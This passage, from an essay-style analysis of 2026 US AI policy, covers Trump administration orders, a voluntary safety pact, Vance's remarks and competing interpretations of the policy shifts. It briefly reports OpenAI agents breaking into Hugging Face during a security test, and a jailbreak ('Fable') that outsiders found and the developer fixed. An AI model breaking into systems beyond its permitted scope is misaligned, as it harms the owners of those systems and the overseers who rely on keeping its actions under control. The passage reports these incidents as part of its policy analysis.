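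Kupor is right that a technical threshold can go out of date. A limit based on training compute, for example, may become outdated as developers learn to do more with less. But a law can specify who decides, what evidence they must use and how their decisions can be appealed, and leave the threshold to an agency. Trump's own June order does something like this by letting the NSA director set the level. Securities law is also a poor substitute for safety rules because it protects investors, which usually doesn't include a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack.

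### Leaving AI to the companies

By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace, and Trump replied that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Datoc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* that on 22 September, the week leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Trump rejected "globalist" control and said the United States would keep racing to lead. He also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In the opinion piece *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's.

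On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact, which he described as "almost a constitution". Under the 308-word text, developers of advanced AI are asked to adopt safety procedures and have in-house staff monitor their work. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the administration had not yet explained how this would work.

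Start-up founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted with the hands-off approach. They had less to lose from unpredictable intervention than the frontier developers, since officials had not been withdrawing start-ups' products. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the pact was "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. Kupor gives the same reason for avoiding fixed rules, but Robinson feared that companies left to themselves would not keep their safeguards up to date either.

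Vance compared the excitement about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with the authorities' response to Covid-19. The Russian newspaper Ведомости reported the remark on 2 October in *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). He presumably meant that frightened officials impose sweeping restrictions and regret them later. But the comparison can also be used against him, because governments that had prepared for a pandemic had better options than closing everything. The closest thing to a lockdown in American AI policy was his own administration's June directive, which came without warning, affected everyone and ended within weeks.

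That weekend Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Kupor, its co-chair, said the group would work for 120 days and might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end around the start of February 2027.

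The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections did not change Trump's position. On 6 November he posted that he supported super intelligence "100%". *트럼프 "초지능은 황금. 100% 지지"…민주發 AI 규제론 견제* (이, 2026) reports the post and describes it as an attempt to hold back growing calls for regulation. In early December developers still had no general federal duty to test frontier models before releasing them.

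### Did the administration change its mind?

One interpretation is that the administration dropped the Paris position once it saw a concrete danger. In Paris, Vance had treated safety as a distraction. Within about two months of Mythos showing what a model could do to the world's software, the government had written a testing scheme and blocked a product used, according to Anthropic, by hundreds of millions of people. Just Security calls the directive a "remarkable contrast" with the earlier policy.

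Later events make it doubtful that evidence of danger changed the administration's mind. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, which was a more concrete danger than a jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws. The break-in should then have led to stricter rules, but Trump refused to slow AI down and left safety to the companies.

The other interpretation is that the administration kept its position and classed cyber risk as national security. The June order supports this. It mentions security repeatedly but never uses the word "safety", and in its opening Trump boasts of refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He had the NSA decide which models count. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* traces the order to months of reported debate inside the administration, with national security concerns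 on one side. Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners, which fits Vance's image of AI as a sword that is dangerous in the wrong hands and his promise in Paris to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries.

This explains the difference between June and September much better. Officials acted when they imagined a foreign attacker using an American model. They did much less when the danger came from the models themselves, as at Hugging Face, where no enemy was directing them. The official tests under the June order measure a model's cyber capabilities, which don't establish whether it will stay under control and follow its instructions.

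Security and safety overlap here. Preventing misuse was part of AI safety at Bletchley, and the remedy for the Fable jailbreak was ordinary safety work, in which outsiders found a weakness, the developer improved its classifier, and a government institute tested the result. By calling this work security, the administration could do it without admitting that Vance's critics had a point. Because they treated the problem as one of security, officials also turned to an export law and restricted people by nationality, even though the fault was in the product.

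The administration abandoned the Paris speech's opposition to excessive regulation, at least for 18 days. Vance had warned that such regulation could kill AI just as it was taking off, and Anthropic argued that applying Lutnick's standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If the administration had followed Vance's rule consistently, it would have asked for evidence before it acted, or chosen a narrower measure.

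Officials also asked OpenAI to limit a model, so personal hostility to Anthropic can't explain all of this severity, though it might explain some, given the Pentagon's earlier designation. By October the Commerce Department had run voluntary reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's sources.

Both interpretations also assume that the administration had a single position. Curi describes Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, encouraging some oversight behind the scenes, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon feared that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Which camp was winning may explain many of the policy shifts, including the broad draft order in May, its replacement in June after Sacks called the president, and the sudden ban and quick retreat. Vance has been on both sides. He held the April call about Mythos and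 wanted to "regulate smartly" in September, but a few weeks later he compared AI regulation with the response to Covid.
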